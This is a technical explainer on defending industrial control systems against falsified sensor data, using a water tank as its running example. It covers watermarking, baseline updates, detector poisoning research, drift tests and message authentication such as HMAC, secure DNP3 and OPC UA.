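ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

Here Q is the covariance of the secret signal, V is the weight on control effort, B describes how commands affect the plant, S accounts for the later consequences of a disturbance, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single pump, the formula reduces to a constant times the variance of the signal. The average rise in the detector's score during a replay is also proportional to that variance, so doubling the rise doubles the loss in control performance. With several pumps or valves, engineers can look for the combination of movements that raises the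 score most for a given loss in performance.

Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, accept this loss of performance in exchange for detection. Azzam and colleagues warn that the loss may be too great where safety is critical. For the tank, a few millimetres of level hardly matter, but the pump must be able to change speed, because frequent extra switching would wear out a pump that can only turn on and off.

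Another design changes the readings instead of the commands. Each sensor alters its output with a secret filter, and the receiver reverses the change. This does not reduce control performance in normal operation, but the sensor must be able to run the filter. The idea resembles message authentication, in which sender and receiver also share a secret.

A secret signal gives little protection against an attacker who can work out its effect and add it to the false readings. The survey by Liu, Mo and Johansson cites research in which the basic scheme failed against such attackers. Most designs also need a precise model of the plant, although one newer algorithm learns the model while it generates the signal.

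*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (2025) compares a new algorithm with a cumulative test that uses a secret signal. The new algorithm was more accurate, but the cumulative test is designed to detect attacks as quickly as possible. Speed would matter more for the tank, because there are only 18 minutes to spare.

### Sensors on a separate path

None of these methods helps if an intruder controls every sensor and actuator. As Urbina and colleagues acknowledge, the residuals can then stay at zero, apart from noise, while the plant moves into any unsafe state. The defender needs at least one measurement that the intruder cannot alter.

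At the tank, the independent check can be the float switch from the input inventory, set at 4.80 metres. It responds directly to the water, so it still works if the gauge's error has grown too slowly for any residual test to detect, or if the gauge is replaying last week's readings. Power grids can use the same principle. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* describes combining protected meters with independent measurements of selected state variables.

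Giving the switch its own cable and alarm is not quite enough, because an intruder with access to the controller could keep the pump running while the alarm sounds. The switch should also cut the pump's power through its own relay.

An independent sensor protects only against the danger it can measure. The switch at 4.80 metres prevents an overflow, but it does not protect against the opposite attack, in which falsely high readings keep the pump off until the tank runs dry. Preventing that requires a second switch, for instance at 0.80 metres. At the evening peak with the pump off, this switch would give 12 minutes' warning before the outlet begins to draw air.

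Azzam and colleagues note that adding sensors to an existing plant is often difficult and expensive. A small utility can add two float switches, but a factory with hundreds of readings has to choose which ones to check with extra sensors. It can decide where to start by using the consequences and tolerable delays listed in its input inventory.

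## Updating the baseline when the plant changes

If a new housing estate raises a water tank's peak evening outflow from 150 to 180 cubic metres an hour, the old baseline's limit of 160 will set off an alarm every evening, and operators will soon learn to ignore it. Adding the new readings to the baseline stops the alarms. But if the extra 30 cubic metres an hour were escaping through a cracked main, the same update would make the leak part of normal operation. An intruder could also get false readings accepted as normal if they were added to the baseline.

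Failing to update the baseline can lead to missed attacks as well as false alarms. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that an attacker can exploit an outdated model because it may no longer recognise an attack as unusual. Operators create the same weakness when they widen every tolerance to reduce false alarms.

### Updating always, never or selectively

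Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, measured both sides of this dilemma. They took saved residuals from four neural-network detectors (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF) and a fifth detector, GeCo, on SWaT, WADI and HAI. For each detector, they used the mean and covariance of its residuals in normal training data as the baseline. They then scored later residuals by half their squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean. An update replaced the baseline without changing the detector.

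The first alarm threshold was the score that 99% of the normal training readings stayed below, so it should have flagged about 1% of later normal readings. On SWaT, it flagged 1.3% of them with GeCo, but 78% to 80% with the four neural detectors. At the town's tank, which is read once a minute, a rate of 80% would mean more than 1,100 false alarms a day.

To compare baselines without depending on one threshold, the researchers used AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack reading gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Suppose two attack readings score 5 and 2, and three normal readings score 1, 1 and 3. The attack reading has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only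 on the order of the scores, a detector can have a high AUC and still raise too many false alarms if its threshold is badly placed. On SWaT, for example, GDN had an AUC of 0.814 with a threshold that flagged 80% of normal readings.

The updating software recalculated the mean and covariance every hour from a 12-hour window that ended one hour earlier. To keep attack data out of these statistics, it skipped the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings scored above the 99.5th percentile of recent scores. It could skip at most 24 updates in a row. This limit prevents a lasting change in the plant from blocking updates permanently, but it also lets data from any attack that lasts more than a day into the statistics.

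A separate screen estimated whether a baseline needed updating at all. It divided the recording into hours and calculated

D = median over all hours of (median score in the hour ÷ (p ÷ 2))

where p is the number of residuals and p ÷ 2 is the average score to expect while the baseline still fits. The medians keep a short disturbance from dominating the result. Shi and colleagues kept the old baseline if D was below 3, considered an update if it was above 10, and gave no advice in between. The screen needs no labels, meaning that nobody has to know which readings were attacks.

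Suppose the tank's level residual is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre a minute, so D is about 0.5. If the utility connects a factory through an unmetered pipe, and the factory draws a constant 24 cubic metres an hour, the level falls 4 millimetres a minute faster than the balance equation predicts. D rises to 16, which triggers the screen's recommendation to update the baseline. A leak of the same size would trigger the same recommendation.

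The table shows the AUC with the old baseline and, in brackets, the change after updating it. An asterisk marks the cases that the screen flagged for an update.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.814 (−0.012)* | 0.450 (+0.335)* | 0.889 (−0.054) |
| FuSAGNet | 0.848 (+0.073)* | 0.458 (+0.316)* | 0.897 (−0.086) |
| TranAD | 0.428 (−0.037)* | 0.583 (+0.204)* | 0.907 (−0.063) |
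| NSIBF | 0.836 (−0.002)* | 0.886 (−0.063) | 0.838 (−0.013) |
| GeCo | 0.887 (−0.369) | 0.675 (−0.097) | 0.865 (−0.003) |

Never updating gave a mean AUC of 0.751, and always updating gave 0.759, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Updating only where the screen indicated it gave 0.809. Every case without an asterisk got worse after an update. Shi and colleagues chose the limits of 3 and 10 by looking at GDN, but when they left GDN out, selective updating still had the highest mean AUC, at 0.805, compared with 0.759 for never updating and 0.747 for always updating.

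A new threshold alone was enough to remove some of the false alarms. For NSIBF on SWaT, a threshold based on the previous 12 hours of scores cut the false-alarm rate from 80.3% to 3.3% and still flagged 71% of attack readings. Updating the mean and covariance as well lowered the share of attack readings flagged to 40%. FuSAGNet flagged more attack readings after a full update (71%) than after a change of threshold alone (20%). Because the results differ between models, a utility should try changing only the threshold first and measure the result.

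### Where selective updating failed

SWaT's ten-hour attack accounts for roughly 70% of the attack readings that Shi and colleagues scored. It can fill most of a 12-hour window, and the baseline then treats it as normal. With hourly updates and no pauses, FuSAGNet's AUC fell from 0.848 to 0.709. Pausing updates when scores were high raised it to 0.920. With the pauses, GDN recovered only part of its loss, and they made no difference for TranAD and GeCo. Because the pauses depend on high scores, they probably help least when a detector barely responds to the attack.

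Frequent updating looks much better without these long attacks. When the researchers left the longest attack in each recording out of the scoring, hourly updates without pauses gave a mean AUC of 0.779, against 0.700 for a fixed baseline. That result would mislead operators who expect only brief disturbances, because a leak or a faulty gauge can easily last ten hours.

The screen also did poorly on a batch distillation plant. It advised an update for 17 of 24 recordings, but results improved on only five of these, worsened on eight and hardly changed on four. The recordings contained process faults instead of attacks, and the window was ten minutes instead of 12 hours, so the cause of the failure is uncertain. A tank that a crew empties and refills for cleaning goes through stages much as a batch does, so the utility should leave the hours of emptying, cleaning and refilling out of any automatic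 update.

Shi and colleagues also judged their policy in hindsight, because the screen summarised each whole recording before deciding whether to update at its start. An operator has only the readings up to now. They suggest a version that looks back over a recent window but have not tested it. The limits are also uncertain, since no value of D on the three main datasets fell between 1.94 and 62.5, which leaves little evidence about how to treat a moderate rise. For now, the screen is better suited to helping an engineer decide where to look than to changing a baseline on its own.

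### Slow changes, sudden changes and attacks

NSA offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes more likely indicate drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones more likely indicate that somebody is trying to compromise the model, because attackers often want a large effect quickly. That is true of many attacks, but the rule is unreliable because an attack can also be gradual and an abrupt change can have a benign cause.

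Legitimate changes are often abrupt. A change of units (which NSA counts as drift), the replacement of a gauge or the opening of a new main can all take effect between one reading and the next. GDN's scores rose in a single step in WADI data labelled as normal operation, and GDN's largest gain came from updating the baseline there.

The rule is even weaker because attacks are rare. If calibrations, repairs and software changes cause ten abrupt changes a year at the tank, and an attack comes once in twenty years and is always abrupt, then only about one abrupt change in 200 is an attack. The speed of a change is therefore weak evidence of its cause, but an abrupt change still deserves a prompt check because it may do damage quickly.

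Trusting slow changes is the more dangerous mistake, because a detector that learns from its own input can gradually learn to accept an attack as normal. Ozbek and colleagues studied contamination of the first baseline, which gives an attacker one opportunity, but each retraining adds another.

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a detector for internet backbone traffic that used PCA. PCA was one of the steadier methods in the tests by Ozbek and colleagues. Three ways of poisoning the training data substantially increased an attacker's chance of going unnoticed. In the slow version, called the Boiling Frog attack, traffic grew by 5% a week, and after three weeks the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector.

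Simple arithmetic shows why it works. Suppose the tank's baseline is an average evening outflow, the check accepts anything within 20 cubic metres an hour of it, and each accepted evening counts for one-thirtieth of the updated average. If the outflow meter always reports the highest value that passes, the average shifts by

k × 20 ÷ 30

after k evenings. After 75 evenings it has risen by 50, and a reading 70 above the true normal value passes. A leak that grows at the right pace has the same effect without any attacker.

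The baseline shifts more slowly if the utility instead averages every evening on record. If the record starts with a full year, the shift is less than 4 cubic metres an hour after 75 evenings and about 14 after a year. But such an average adapts just as slowly to the new housing estate. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives general limits on such shifts for detectors that measure the distance from a moving average. The limits depend on how much of the data the attacker controls and how many false alarms the defender accepts.

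### Poisoning a detector in a water plant

Industrial detectors have the same weakness. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested an autoencoder that retrained itself using only data that had raised no alarm. Their simulated attacker controlled one sensor and knew the detector completely. The attacker falsified the data in stretches, each a little closer to the final false reading. Once the detector had accepted one stretch and retrained on it, the next could go further.

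The researchers tried this on seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank level. When the detector processed two readings at a time, the simpler of their two methods hid all seven attacks after 1 to 11 falsified stretches. When it processed 30 at a time, the same method hid six attacks but needed 5 to 39 stretches. The two attacks that changed the level gradually were the easiest to hide, needing only one or two stretches at the detector's usual threshold. A rule based on speed would classify these gradual changes as drift.

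Halving the threshold also made many of the attempts fail, and on SWaT the researchers could cut it to a quarter without causing false alarms. A utility that retrains automatically should therefore set the threshold for accepting training data as low as the noise allows, even if the threshold for alerting an operator is higher. A long campaign also gives operators more chances to notice the attack, and normal changes in the plant can undo its effect.

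*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later added a simulated chemical plant whose controllers reacted to the false readings. These reactions made the attacks harder to plan and easier to detect. The researchers also trained a different type of network on data designed to poison the autoencoder. The poisoning weakened the second network's response by a similar amount, but never enough to hide the attack. Running two different detectors therefore gives some protection during retraining, though these tests used artificial signals.

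An equation that is never retrained offers a firmer defence. *BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps changing the network addresses of plant equipment to confuse intruders. A neural model of the process, retrained on historian data, checks that each change is safe. In simulated attacks on SWaT, poisoning 10% of the retraining records led the model to approve an unsafe action in 78.5% of trials. Two added rules reduced this to 12.1%.

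One rule raises an alarm when the model and the sensors agree but the tank's water balance does not hold, which suggests that the model has learned false readings. The other raises an alarm when the balance holds but the model and the sensors disagree, provided the gap opened within an hour. A gap that opens over weeks counts as a maintenance matter. Detecting slow poisoning therefore depends almost entirely on the balance check.

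The balance check has a tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour. SWaT's first tank has a floor of about 1.45 square metres, so a false level could drift by up to 24 centimetres an hour without failing the check. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also exclude attackers who know the equation and falsify readings and command records together. The check therefore doesn't replace regular dipstick readings.

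### What a drift test can contribute

A statistical drift test compares recent data with older data and reports a difference too large to be chance. DDM (drift detection method) checks for a rise in a model's error rate, and its variant EDDM tracks the spacing between errors. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), on power-grid measurements, recommends ADWIN because its window adjusts to the rate of change.

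The same work advises giving priority to recent data that contradict earlier assumptions. This helps a model keep up with changing load on the grid, but it also helps an attacker, because the model gives the same priority to false readings that contradict those assumptions.

A drift test cannot establish why the readings changed. According to *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025), such tests typically assume that anomalies are negligible or absent. During a transition, the readings mix old and new patterns, and new normal behaviour is hard to tell from a fault. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoned data from networks of connected devices, the number of drifts reported by the drift detector EDDM varied with the classifier and with the type and amount of poisoning, so the count is a poor indicator of an attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical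 Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, show that attacks on malware classifiers also affect drift detectors, but in different ways, so the utility cannot assume that an attack would leave its drift test unaffected.

*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that a detector's decision boundary can become invalid even when the distribution of the data stays the same. At the tank, a worn pump might use more electricity for the same flow. If its electricity use stays within the usual range because it runs at lower speeds, testing each signal alone won't reveal the change. The utility should test the residuals as well as the readings, because the relation between power and flow has changed.

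The number of readings a test needs depends on the size of the change. To detect a shift of size Δ in an average, when single values scatter with standard deviation σ, the usual approximation is

n = 2 × (2.58 + 1.28)² × (σ ÷ Δ)² ≈ 30 × (σ ÷ Δ)²

where n is the number of independent values needed both before and after the change. The constants give a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the shift.

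Suppose the tank's evening peaks scatter by 10 cubic metres an hour from day to day. When the first families move into the estate and raise the peaks by 5, the test needs about 120 evenings (four months) of data on each side of the change. Detecting the full increase of 30 would take about four evenings on each side, although the approximation is rough for so few values. If the older record is very long, about half as many new evenings are enough.

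Readings taken a minute apart are not independent, so the test needs more of them. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.9 that fades steadily with distance, it needs about 19 times as many, so the 120 independent values become roughly 2,300 readings, or 38 hours of data. It is still better to compare whole weeks with whole weeks, or the test may flag the difference between a Friday and a Sunday as drift. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm chance will also flag drift three or four times a year, on average, in a plant that hasn't changed. Each alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but is not enough on its own to justify updating the baseline.

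### An update procedure

An update should begin with a physical explanation for the change in readings. The best evidence is a work order that matches the time of the change, such as a record that a technician replaced the level gauge on 3 March. Without a work order, an independent measurement can be used instead. For the housing estate, the district meters should show about 30 cubic metres an hour of extra demand, in the right streets. If they show no increase, the outflow meter may be wrong or water may be escaping before it reaches the district. A work order can also be wrong, so a technician should still compare the new gauge with a dipstick.

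The utility then puts the new readings in quarantine, a separate store that neither the baseline nor any training program can use. They stay there for two or three months, because a hidden intrusion may take that long to discover, and the old baseline remains in use during that time. To stop the nightly false alarms, an engineer can set a temporary outflow limit of 190, with a written reason and an expiry date. The balance equation and the float switches need no change.

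NSA calls for verifying and validating new data each time they enter a model, to the same security standards as the original training data. At the tank, this means checking the new data against logs, physical relations and dipstick readings, as was done for the first baseline. The agency also wants data cleaned before every training run.

Next, the utility builds a candidate baseline and runs it alongside the old one on stored test cases. It has to test the model with the same residual mean and covariance that it will use in operation, because a better fit to normal data doesn't guarantee better detection. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to GDN that reduced its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27.3%. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 67% to 72% when they kept the residuals' old mean and covariance, but fell to 50% when they recalculated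 both.

The results for the tank might look like this, with outflows in cubic metres an hour:

| Stored case | Old baseline | Candidate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge freezes with 90 coming in and 60 going out | Alarm after 11 minutes | Alarm after 11 minutes | Pass |
| Main bursts, outflow 400 | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| Ordinary evening with the new estate, outflow 180 | False alarm | No alarm | Pass |
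| Night-time leak raises outflow from 20 to 45 | Alarm | No alarm | Fail |

The failure in the last row would need an explanation. Perhaps a pipe joint on the estate leaked throughout the quarantine period, so the candidate learned a night-time outflow that was too high. The utility would then repair the joint and repeat the recording.

Old cases sometimes need adjusting before they make a fair test. A recorded leak that raised the evening outflow from 150 to 175 cubic metres an hour was abnormal at the time, but 175 is ordinary now. The test should use the current evening peak of 180 plus the leak's 25, which gives 205.

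The comparison should also include the first approved baseline, because small updates can add up to a change that would be rejected if it were proposed all at once. If each monthly update moves the accepted level by 2 centimetres, every step looks harmless, but after a year the level has moved 24 centimetres, most of the 30 between the tank's upper limit and its overflow pipe.

Two people who did not prepare the data should approve the candidate, one who knows the process and one responsible for security. NSA advises storing each changed item as a new entry with its changes documented. For a baseline, that entry would include the work order, the test results and both signatures. Hourly updates like those Shi and colleagues tested leave no time for these steps. A plant that needs hourly updates can let the software adjust thresholds within limits the two approvers have set, and use the full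 procedure only for changes to the baseline itself.

The utility keeps the old version of the baseline in case it needs to go back. Running both versions for a few weeks shows when they disagree, and an operator should examine those hours before the old one stops raising alarms. Returning to an old version is simple after a bad statistical update, but not after an equipment change. If the new gauge has a different range, the old baseline works only with the matching conversion setting. The utility should therefore store the controller's settings and the conversion software's version with each baseline.

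## Proving which device sent a live reading

None of the checks so far shows which device sent a reading. A level of 2.80 metres that reaches the tank's supervisory computer over Modbus may have come from the controller or from a laptop plugged into the same network, and the two messages would look the same. Authentication lets the receiver confirm that a reading came from a device with a particular secret key and that nobody changed the reading on the way.

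Most plants don't authenticate the devices that send readings, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide written with the FBI and three US departments. Zero trust means trusting no user or device merely because it is inside the network, and assuming that an intruder has already got in. The guide warns against copying office security into plants, where equipment stays in service for decades and can rarely stop for an update. It generally ranks authentication and integrity above encryption. For a water tank, this ranking is clearly right, because an intruder who changes the level reading can cause a spill, while one who only learns the level can do little with it.

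### One authenticated reading, step by step

Suppose the tank's controller and the computer that runs the planning model share a secret key, K. Every minute they do the following:

1. The controller writes a message m with its own name, the sensor's name, the value, the unit, the time and a sequence number, for example "controller 1, level, 3.20 m, 14:05:00, no. 48,211".
2. It computes a message authentication code (MAC), a short code that depends on both m and K, and sends the two together.
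3. The receiver computes the code again from the message and its own copy of K. If the codes differ, somebody changed the message or the sender doesn't have K.
4. The receiver rejects the message if its sequence number is not higher than the last one accepted.
5. It also rejects the message if the time is more than five minutes old or lies in the future.

Many industrial protocols use a MAC called HMAC, which consists of two nested hashes:

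HMAC(K, m) = H(K₂ ‖ H(K₁ ‖ m))

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and K₁ and K₂ are two variants of K. A single hash of the key and the message would be weaker because, with SHA-256, somebody who has seen one valid code could add text to the end of the message and work out the new code without knowing the key. The outer hash prevents this. Even if a protocol shortens the code to 64 bits, a random guess has a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of passing.

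The sequence number stops an intruder from resending an old message, but it does not prevent delays. Somebody who controls the network could delay every message by ten minutes and still deliver them in order. The time limit prevents this, but it still allows a delay of just under five minutes. When the tank is filling fastest, the level rises by 1.7 centimetres a minute, so a delayed reading can be about 8 centimetres too low. The limit also depends on the receiver's clock, so an intruder who sets that clock back by ten minutes can make old messages look recent.

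A challenge avoids the need for a clock. The receiver sends a random number, and the sender includes it in the next MAC, so that MAC cannot have been computed before the receiver sent the number. The method needs a two-way link.

### MACs and digital signatures

A digital signature needs no shared secret, because the receiver cannot sign anything with the public key it uses for checking.

| | MAC | Digital signature |
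|---|---|---|
| Keys | One secret for each pair of devices | One private key per device; the public key can go to everyone |
| Speed | Fast, even on small controllers | Much slower |
| After a break-in at the receiver | The intruder can forge readings in the sensor's name | The intruder still cannot sign for the sensor |
| Proof for a third party | None, because the receiver could have made the code itself | Yes, if the private key has stayed private |

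The last row matters in a dispute. If the tank overflows and an insurer asks what the gauge was reading at the time, a MAC can't prove the reading to the insurer, because the utility holds the same key and could have computed the MAC afterwards.

In electrical substations, the method of proving which device sent a message must be fast, because certain protection messages have to arrive within 3 milliseconds. The 2007 edition of the power industry's security standard for these messages, IEC 62351-6, recommended digital signatures, which proved too slow. Presekal, Rajkumar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enhancing Brownfield Digital Substation Cyber Security with HMAC Authentication* that the 2020 edition recommends HMAC instead.

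Many systems combine the two methods. The devices use signatures to identify each other and agree on a shared key, then protect each reading with a MAC. CISA's *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024) notes that such communication often depends on public-key cryptography even where shared keys protect most of the data. A large quantum computer could forge today's common signatures but would do little against MACs with long keys, so a tank gauge that will still be in use in 2045 needs software that can switch to a new signature method.

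### How secure DNP3 authenticates a reading

DNP3 is the most widely used protocol for electricity transmission and distribution in North America, according to the DNP Users Group's *Innovative Technology for Reliable and Secure OT Communications*, and water utilities use it too. The original protocol has no authentication, but an extension standardised in 2012, Secure Authentication version 5, adds it.

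*Secure Authentication in the Grid* (Cremers, Dehnel-Wild and Milner, 2017) describes three levels of keys. Staff first deliver a long-term key and an "update key" to each device over a secure channel, such as a USB stick. The control centre then uses the update key to send the device two session keys, one for each direction of traffic. Session keys expire after about 15 minutes or 1,000 critical messages, so a stolen one is soon useless. After a restart, the devices agree on new session keys before they exchange any authenticated data.

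When the tank's controller reports a level, the control centre replies with a challenge containing random data and a sequence number. The controller sends back an HMAC of the challenge and the reading, and the control centre accepts the reading only if the HMAC is correct. After one such exchange, a faster mode lets the controller send the reading, the next sequence number and the HMAC in a single message. This HMAC still covers the last challenge, so the control centre rejects messages recorded before that challenge.

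Cremers and colleagues modelled the whole protocol in Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, and gave the attacker full control of the network. They proved that the core design meets its goals, and found that an attack reported in earlier research does not work against the standard. The proof assumes flawless cryptography and a correct implementation. It also does not cover careless key storage by a utility, and the standard warns that storing update keys insecurely compromises the entire mechanism.

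*Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) recommends secure DNP3 and OPC UA where a plant needs both authentication and encryption. Version 5 of secure DNP3 provides authentication, but it encrypts only the keys it distributes, not the readings. Its forthcoming successor, version 6, adds elliptic-curve cryptography. *QUIC-TRIP* (2026) already calls version 6 the current version, but IEEE's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) proposed giving the revision of the DNP3 standard until the end of 2027.

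### What plants use in practice

In February 2026, CISA published a report on why operators don't use secure protocols. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the agency said that secure versions had existed for more than two decades. The secure variant of Modbus came later. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) dates it to 2018 and describes its adoption as limited, which is understandable because controllers last for decades.

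CISA interviewed operators in five sectors, including water and energy. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that the operators wanted signed messages but put off introducing them because of cost, complexity and fear of interrupting the plant. A plant can sign its readings without encrypting them, but many operators believed that secure communication always means encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace.

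OPC UA, a newer protocol that often connects controllers with supervisory software, has built-in authentication. It can sign messages, sign and encrypt them, or do neither, in a mode called None. In *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*, Pinto counted 14,220 OPC UA servers reachable from the internet between June 2024 and June 2025. More than half let anyone read data without logging in. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, 80% offered None. Pinto treats all of these as sending unprotected data, but a server can offer None alongside safer modes, so the 29% that offered only None is a firmer figure.

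Security seems to have improved little in five years. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) found that 26% of 1,114 reachable servers had security completely disabled and that 92% had some deficiency in their settings. The two scans used different methods, and some of the servers in the later one were probably decoys set up by researchers. Neither scan covered servers inside closed networks, whose operators may be more careful than people who connect a plant to the internet, or may rely on the firewall and leave security off.

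The OPC UA design has also had weaknesses. Diemunsch, Hirschi and Kremer (2025) analysed versions 1.04 and 1.05 in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OPC UA* and found several new vulnerabilities. The new version of the standard includes most of their proposed fixes, but controllers already in use don't benefit until someone updates their software.

In power systems, the IEC 62351 standards add authentication to several protocols, including the fast substation messages mentioned above. Surace (2026), in *Securing the Energy Transition*, calls the adoption of IEC 62351 and secure DNP3 inconsistent. Kiran, Chaitanya and Gurrala (2026) report in *Study of Cybersecurity in Power Automation* that many device makers don't support key parts of IEC 62351. The researchers tested add-on boxes that supply the missing functions in a laboratory copy of a substation. The boxes occasionally rejected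 messages while changing security states, and operators needed extra steps to diagnose faults. The researchers conclude that the limit is often how manageable the system is rather than how fast the cryptography runs.

A plant without authentication can still monitor the timing of its messages. CISA suggests an alarm when one device sends messages too often. The tank's controller sends one level reading a minute, so two in the same minute suggest a second sender. An intruder who blocks the real readings before sending false ones would avoid this alarm.

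### Where trust starts

A MAC or signature protects a reading only after a device adds it to the reading, so the utility needs another reason to trust everything before that point. The device can be the level gauge, the controller or a gateway, which is a separate box that collects readings from older equipment and signs them.

The tank's gauge sends its value as a current, which cannot carry a signature, so signing in the gauge would require a digital model with its own key. The controller could sign the reading instead, but the cable from the gauge would still be exposed. An intruder who disconnects the gauge and feeds 12.96 milliamps into the cable makes a level of 3.20 metres read as 2.80, and the controller signs the false value. If a gateway does the signing, the intruder could instead alter the Modbus message between the controller and the gateway.

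| Tampering at the tank | Gauge signs | Controller signs | Gateway signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message altered between the gateway and the model | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Modbus message altered between the controller and the gateway | Detected | Detected | Undetected |
| Value forced or range setting changed in the controller | Detected | Undetected | Undetected |
| False signal fed into the gauge's cable | Detected | Undetected | Undetected |
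| Zero point or software changed in the gauge | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |
| Gauge lifted 40 centimetres off the tank floor | Undetected | Undetected | Undetected |

The third row matters because of malware like Stuxnet, which replayed recorded values. If the controllers had signed their data, they would have signed the replayed values too, with fresh timestamps and correct sequence numbers.

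The "detected" entries also assume that the signed number reaches the model's computer unchanged. The planning model uses a volume of 320 cubic metres, but the signature covers a level of 3.20 metres, and the original signature can't verify a value that has been converted or averaged. The system can either send the signed readings with the converted value, so that the receiver can repeat the calculation, or have the conversion software check each incoming signature and sign its own output. The second option also requires trusting the conversion software.

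CISA prefers secure versions of protocols where the equipment supports them, and considers gateways the next best solution. IEEE (2026) has published a standard for adding integrity protection to older serial links in substations. Presekal and colleagues built inexpensive add-on devices from commodity hardware such as the Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, and met the substation time limits in tests with commercial relays. For the tank, a gateway in the same locked cabinet as the controller is a sensible start. Modbus then runs unprotected over only half a metre of cable, and an intruder needs a key to the cabinet or control of the controller.

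The rest of the zero-trust guide addresses that second possibility. It recommends setting permissions for individual data points in a controller, so that software that needs to read the level cannot also change the gauge's range setting. Changing a critical controller's program should require a second proof of identity, which in a plant is often physical access. Outside technicians should get access only during an agreed maintenance window. Plants also need documented emergency accounts, because locking an operator out of the pump controls during an overflow is also dangerous.

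### Storing keys and renewing certificates

If a device keeps its key in ordinary memory, anyone who copies the memory can impersonate the device from anywhere. A security chip makes copying much harder because it computes the MAC or signature internally and never releases the key. The chip does not check whether the data it signs is true, so an intruder who controls the gauge's main processor can pass it a false level and receive a valid signature. The intruder loses this ability once the utility removes them from the gauge, whereas someone with a stolen key could keep forging readings until the key was replaced.

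Each device needs its own key. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* found the same certificates on hundreds of systems, and a signature made with such a certificate shows only that one of those systems sent the data.

A certificate ties a public key to a named device. A new gauge generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the utility's certificate authority, the server that issues certificates. A technician compares serial numbers to confirm that the request came from the gauge in the tank, and the authority then signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to that gauge until a certain date. Before that date, the gauge creates new keys and signs the renewal request with its old private key, so nobody has to visit the tank again. If somebody steals or replaces the gauge, the utility revokes the certificate.

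Renewing certificates is simple for four devices, but a utility with 200 devices and two-year certificates has about two renewals a week. Help Net Security reports that this work often has no clear owner, because operations staff look after the devices and security staff look after the certificates. Certificate checks also depend on the device's clock, so a controller whose clock resets to 1970 after a power cut will treat every certificate as not yet valid.

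Operators told CISA they feared that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message. Signing without encryption reduces this risk because the receiver can still read a level reading of, say, 4.90 metres and pass it on with a warning that its origin is unconfirmed. Some operators plan not to enforce expiry dates at first. That is reasonable for a known gauge whose renewal is a week late, but a revoked certificate needs stricter treatment because someone else may have the key.

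### One-way links out of the plant

Some models run outside the plant network, for example on a supplier's servers. A data diode can send readings to these models without giving anyone a way into the network. In a common design, an optical fibre has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error or stolen password can make it carry a command back to the plant.

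A data diode carries messages in only one direction, so the receiver cannot send a challenge or ask for a lost message to be resent. Authentication across the diode therefore has to rely on sequence numbers and timestamps, and a gap in the sequence is the only sign that a reading was lost. The plant can send every reading twice to make such gaps rare.

A diode forces data to flow in one direction, but it doesn't check whether a reading is correct or which device sent it. It also suits only models that advise. The tank's planning model sends pump commands, which can't return through the diode, so it would have to run inside the plant. It also needs a demand forecast from outside, which would have to enter through a separate, restricted connection. CISA wants plants to encrypt data that enters or leaves the control network, especially over lines the plant doesn't own.

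### A fingerprint circuit for sensor readings

A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that identifies a chip by its small manufacturing variations, which differ from chip to chip. The circuit receives a number, called the challenge, and returns a response that depends on those variations. It can produce a key when needed, so the device doesn't have to store one.

In *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection*, Oun, Das and colleagues (2026) propose using such a circuit to check readings from a water tank's level sensor. Their design has 18 inverters, the simplest kind of logic circuit. For each challenge, it measures how much each inverter distorts a signal and compares the result with a stored average to produce one bit per inverter. During an enrolment period, when the sensor is assumed to be healthy, the system stores pairs of tank levels and 18-bit responses.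 Later, it checks whether the current pair matches a stored one. It runs this check only when the level is within 2 units of a multiple of 20 on a scale from 0 to 300, which covers a fifth of the scale. At other levels, it keeps the result of the last check.

A second, "temporal" check raises an alarm if the difference between the highest and lowest of the most recent readings exceeds the largest such difference seen during enrolment.

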